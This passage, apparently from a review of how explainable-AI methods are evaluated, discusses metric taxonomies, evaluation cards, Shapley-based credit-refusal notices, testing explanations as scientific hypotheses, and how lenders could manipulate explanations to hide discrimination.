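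BatchTopK's failure on equally common features is a good example, because sparse autoencoders are meant to recover features from activity of exactly this form. TopK recovered nearly all of these features from the same data, so they were recoverable. BatchTopK's supporters could still question how Korznikov and colleagues trained it, but not whether the target was fair.

Many other failures are much weaker evidence against a method. The gradient's failure in the thermometer model counts only against using it to learn about the data. Integrated Gradients did worse than guessing at detecting concepts in *AxBench*, but it is meant for a different task, dividing up a change in output. KernelSHAP's score on the time series may be due to its being given more than a thousand separate features. Exact edge patching can measure the effect of each connection correctly and still fail to identify the circuit,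 though that failure is serious for anyone using it to find circuits.

Passing a test is always weaker evidence than failing one, because a method that succeeds in one case can fail in the next. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features when all were equally common, but 43% when some were rare.

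## Evaluation practices proposed in place of a single ranking

Because known-answer tests, faithfulness metrics and user trials cannot rank all explanation methods, some researchers have proposed procedures for judging one result at a time.

### Declaring what a metric assumes

The simplest proposal is to document every metric properly. In their review, Dembinsky and colleagues found more than 400 metrics in 362 publications and merged similar ones into 41 groups. They sorted the groups by the quality each measures, the types of explanation it suits, and how much the evaluator has to change the model or the data.

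An auditor can use this classification to choose metrics. To check explanations from a bank's live system, for example, the auditor should exclude metrics that alter or retrain the model or need specially built data, because they test a method in general rather than the explanations customers receive. This leaves 33 groups of metrics, and far fewer once the auditor keeps only those that suit the type of explanation being checked.

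| Type of explanation | Groups with reported use | Groups including possible adaptations |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attributions | 25 | 25 |
| Examples, including counterfactuals | 15 | 25 |
| Simple models that imitate the original | 11 | 21 |
| Concepts | 6 | 22 |
| Written explanations | 2 | 17 |

On average, researchers have used each group of metrics on only 1.4 of the five types of explanation, and 19 groups suit just one type. Fifteen groups could in principle cover all five, but these include running time and explanation size, which don't show whether an explanation is right. An auditor who wants to compare a heat map with a written explanation therefore has few tried metrics to choose from.

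The classification helps less once the auditor has picked a group, because Dembinsky and colleagues merged metrics that differ only in their settings. Changing one such setting, the number of features removed at a time, reversed occlusion's faithfulness correlation in the fire-alarm example.

Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, propose a form that anyone publishing a new metric would fill in, much as Moshkovitz and colleagues propose a checklist for explainability papers. The form's 12 fields include the property the metric targets, its assumptions, the evidence that it works and the cases where it fails. Under "gaming risk", the metric's inventors would describe how a method could score well without giving better explanations.

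In their worked example, Gipiškis and Kurasova complete a card for the deletion curve. They state that the metric needs a meaningful replacement value that doesn't break the model. They note that a method could game the metric by picking pixels whose removal makes the image look unnatural, so that the network loses confidence for the wrong reason. If deletion and insertion disagree, they recommend that an auditor looking for the features a model cannot do without give priority to deletion.

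The example contains a slip that could confuse users. Gipiškis and Kurasova write that the gaming method would get a "high" score, but for deletion a low score is better. The form has no field to indicate whether higher or lower scores are better.

A more important gap is that the card describes a metric but not each use of it. A card for deletion includes a warning that the baseline matters, but readers still need to know whether a later study used black or blurred pixels. An auditor would have to add the exact baseline, how many features the metric removes at a time and how it combines the results.

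To encourage adoption, Gipiškis and Kurasova would start with workshops and add the cards to existing reproducibility checklists. Language models could draft the factual fields, and researchers would write the ones that need judgement. They have not tested whether cards improve evaluations, and they accept that a card doesn't settle which properties an explanation should have. Two researchers could fill in their cards honestly and still be using metrics that rank the same methods in opposite orders.

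### Choosing a test for credit denials

A card records choices but not the reasons for them. Shanklin and colleagues look for those reasons in the setting where people use an explanation. Their example is the notice an American lender must send when it refuses credit.

US law requires a lender's notice of refusal to state the "principal reasons". Under the official commentary, the lender must accurately describe factors it actually considered and may not leave out a principal one. It doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and it may choose its own method for selecting the reasons. The commentary's examples include comparing the applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or with everyone who applied. In 2022 the regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, stated that the duty applied fully to complex algorithms. It withdrew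 that guidance in 2025, but the duty remains.

Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to generate these reasons, and the bank later applied for a patent on it:

1. Group related features into factors that an applicant can understand, such as credit history.
2. Choose a reference profile that the bank would approve.
3. Use Shapley values to divide the difference in risk between the applicant and the reference among the factors.
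4. Name the factors with the largest values in the notice.

Shanklin and colleagues show that this is equivalent to choosing the notice with the best score on a version of faithfulness correlation:

$$\mathrm{Corr}_{D}\left(s(x) - s(x \text{ with } D \text{ reset}),\ \frac{|N \cap D|}{k}\right).$$

Here $s$ is the log-odds of default, a measure of risk. $D$ is a set of factors that the test resets to their reference values, and $N$ is the set of $k$ factors in the notice. The sets $D$ have the same weights that make LIME return Shapley values. A notice scores well if resetting more of its factors tends to lower the risk more. The bank has to defend its choice of reference profile and its choice of rule for sharing out joint effects.

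The reference profile can change the main reason. Suppose the log-odds fall by 0.2 for each year of credit history and rise by 0.05 for each percentage point of available credit in use. An applicant has four years of history and uses 70% of the available credit. If the reference is a borderline customer with five years of history and 50% use, credit history accounts for 0.2 of the gap in log-odds and credit use for 1.0. If the reference is an excellent customer with 20 years of history and 40% use, credit history accounts for 3.2 and credit use for 1.5.

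Shanklin and colleagues argue that a reference close to the borderline is better suited to a lender's refusal notice. The notice has to explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them, and one of the methods in the official commentary uses that comparison. A borderline reference also shows applicants where they fell short. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, although its inventors illustrated it with a much stronger profile.

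This argument narrows the choice but does not settle it. A customer with ten years of credit history who uses 70% of their credit is exactly as risky as the borderline customer above, but compared with that person, the applicant's whole gap in risk is due to credit history. Averaging over many borderline customers, as the commentary suggests, would make the result less dependent on one profile.

The setting is less useful for joint effects. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high credit use raise the log-odds by 4 when they occur together, but neither has an effect alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5.

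| Factor | Shapley value | Reduction in risk if the applicant corrects only this |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High credit use | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent enquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name the missed payments and the enquiries. If the credit-use figure were a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. Yet for someone 3.5 above the cut-off, correcting that figure alone would be enough for approval, while correcting either named factor alone would not.

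Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this case but fail in others. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor gets any credit. The same happens to the alarm's smoke detectors under occlusion. The law requires lenders to name their reasons but not to measure them, so it doesn't settle the matter either. Shanklin and colleagues leave the question open.

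The grouping of features matters too. If the bank combined credit history and credit use into one factor, that factor would receive the full 4 and come first in the notice. Shanklin and colleagues take the grouping as given, so a lender who followed their approach would still have to justify its grouping.

### Testing an explanation as a hypothesis

A credit notice only has to be accurate about the lender's model, but scientists often use explanations to learn about the world. Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, argue that scientists should treat these explanations as hypotheses and test them with new evidence. They compare untested explanations with "just so stories" in evolutionary biology, where anyone who tries hard enough can invent a use for any trait.

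A good test separates a hypothesis $H$ from a rival $H'$ that explains the existing evidence $B$ as well. The researcher looks for new evidence $E$ that should appear if $H$ is right and should not appear if $H'$ is right:

$$P(E \mid H, B) \approx 1, \qquad P(E \mid H', B) \approx 0 .$$

Robert Brown, for example, saw pollen grains jittering in water, which might have been due to a vital force. He then saw grains of lifeless matter do the same, which ruled that explanation out.

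Boge and Mosig discuss, as an example, a study by Schuhmacher and colleagues, who trained a network to recognise tumours in images of tissue. Heat maps showed which regions had influenced the network most. The hypothesis was that these regions were cancerous, and a rival hypothesis was that the network was responding to bright pixels. The researchers stained the tissue to locate the tumours independently, and the results were consistent with the heat maps.

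| Claim | Prediction | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The heat map marks tumours | Staining shows tumour in the highlighted regions | Staining shows healthy tissue there |
| The network relies on those regions | Altering them changes the network's output | The output stays the same |

Staining tests only the claim about the tissue. A method could pass by finding tumours without depending on the network, so anyone who wants to explain the network also has to test the second claim. In that test, an unchanged output refutes the claim only if the alteration removed the information.

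The strength of the staining result also depends on the samples. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test severe if it would probably have exposed an error had there been one. Suppose the network is equally likely at first to recognise tumours or to detect only brightness, and a network that recognises tumours would match the stain 90% of the time. If tumours are usually bright, a brightness detector might match 60% of the time, so a match raises the probability that the network recognises tumours only from 50% to 60%. With samples in which a brightness detector would match just 10% of the time, a match raises that probability to 90%.

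Boge and Mosig consider an example from drug research the most successful. Feldmann and colleagues trained models to predict which compounds act on two biological targets instead of one. In some cases, Shapley values highlighted a caffeine structure, which suggested that caffeine was responsible for the activity on both targets. A search of published experiments then found a separate class of caffeine compounds that acted on both targets.

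Boge and Mosig conclude that a connection with caffeine was the only reasonable explanation left. This conclusion is too strong, because a search for supporting cases might easily have missed evidence against the hypothesis. The original data contained a few caffeine compounds that acted on only one target, and the models got nearly all of them wrong. These errors are good evidence that the models relied on caffeine, but the compounds also show that caffeine alone doesn't guarantee action on both targets. Boge and Mosig suggest a more severe test comparing large, varied groups of compounds with and without caffeine.

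Some explanations lead to no new prediction. Wagner and colleagues built a network that detects tumours with a particular DNA-repair fault, and its heat maps highlighted mucus-rich tissue that doctors already associated with the fault. Researchers had used that knowledge to interpret the heat maps, so the match could not test the explanation, as Boge and Mosig point out.

Testing explanations by experiment works even when researchers disagree about what an explanation is, because the experiment doesn't depend on how anyone arrived at the hypothesis. For the same reason, a successful experiment supports the explanation it tested but only weakly supports the method that suggested it. To show that a method is a good source of hypotheses, researchers would have to compare its success rate with that of a simpler method over many experiments.

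### Judging a method by its own paradigm

Mattioli and colleagues argue that methods belong to different paradigms. If so, a more cautious evaluator would identify a method's paradigm from its original paper and then use only tests that fit that paradigm's assumptions. LRP's inventors argued that its heat maps looked right, so the evaluator would test LRP by asking people whether they do, and would test the gradient by checking the mathematics.

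This would prevent some unfair tests, such as marking Integrated Gradients down for highlighting the leaf next to a butterfly.

The practice could also protect a method from justified criticism. Mattioli and colleagues place guided backpropagation in the logical positivist paradigm, where the argument for a method doesn't rest on results. A defender of guided backpropagation could therefore dismiss the finding that its heat maps don't depend on the model. Similarly, a method that aims to match human expectations would be safe from criticism as long as people liked its output, even if that output was unrelated to the model.

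A better rule is to choose tests that fit the claim someone makes with an explanation, not the philosophy of the method's inventor. Mattioli and colleagues leave room for this rule because they allow later researchers to justify a method on new grounds. For example, someone who uses LRP to tell a doctor what a network relied on is making a claim about the network, and critics can test that claim whatever LRP's inventors believed about explanations.

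### Who should choose the explanation

The party that gives an explanation often has an interest in making one claim rather than another. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings, such as a team debugging its own model, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining a refusal to a customer who may challenge it. Conflicting explanations can help the team understand its model, but they let the bank pick the one that suits it.

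Suppose a bank's model penalises women. The bank could hide this without reporting any false numbers. If it calculates interventional SHAP values for a female applicant using only other women as the reference data, sex receives exactly zero, because replacing her sex with theirs changes nothing. Bordt and colleagues give a similar example with two groups of people, in which changing the reference data moves almost all the credit from one feature to another.

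They also found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person in a German credit dataset. On diabetes data, a linear regression and a random forest performed about equally well and made the same prediction in 94% of cases, but SHAP could explain the same prediction differently depending on the model. A bank could therefore also influence its explanations by choosing which model to use.

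Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, describe how a company could, without changing the model, switch to another explanation method, change the settings, or rerun a method that involves chance until it liked the result. They show the effect of switching methods on one applicant whom a model had refused credit. To get an approval, one algorithm changed only the bank-account entry, another only the entry for other investments, and a third all 14 entries, including sex.

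Rerunning the same method can be just as effective. If LIME puts an applicant's postcode among the top three features in 80% of runs, a bank that runs it ten times has an 89% chance of getting at least one list without the postcode.

Goethals and colleagues think companies might do such things to hide discrimination, avoid blame for an accident or make money. In one scenario, a rejected job applicant learns that knowing Python would have secured an interview, and sees an advertisement for a Python course next to the explanation. The cases are imagined, so they show that abuse is possible but not how common it is.

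In the short term, Goethals and colleagues want regulators to require companies to disclose their explanation method and its settings. This would reveal that the bank had used only women as the reference data, but not that it had run LIME ten times, because the settings were the same each time. To keep it from choosing among runs, the bank would also have to fix the starting point of its random number generator before seeing any results. In the longer term, Goethals and colleagues want governments to agree on which method to use in which situation and to give the people affected a say. They also want independent auditors to check that companies comply.

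Bordt and colleagues doubt that auditing explanations would achieve much. They argue that checks can exclude unreasonable methods, such as those that ignore the model, but cannot show which of two plausible explanations is more correct. The second claim is too strong if a regulator has specified the question an explanation must answer, because one explanation can then be right and another wrong. Their concern still applies if a bank can choose the question, because it can then choose among plausible explanations.

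Like Bilodeau and colleagues, they recommend testing the model directly. They would also have the examiner ignore the bank's explanations. For example, the examiner could change the postcode in real applications, but the test has to be large enough to be severe. If postcode matters for 5% of applicants, a test on 20 random applications has a 36% chance of missing it, while a test on 59 has a less than 5% chance. Even a large test would not show whether the model uses other features as substitutes for postcode.

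Explanation methods are still useful to an examiner who can test the model directly, because a model with hundreds of features allows far too many tests to run them all. Attributions can suggest where to start, provided the examiner calculates them rather than the bank. A rejected applicant usually cannot query the model and has to rely on the notice. A regulator could protect applicants by fixing the reference profile and the grouping of factors before the bank sees their applications, although the bank could still choose between similarly accurate models.
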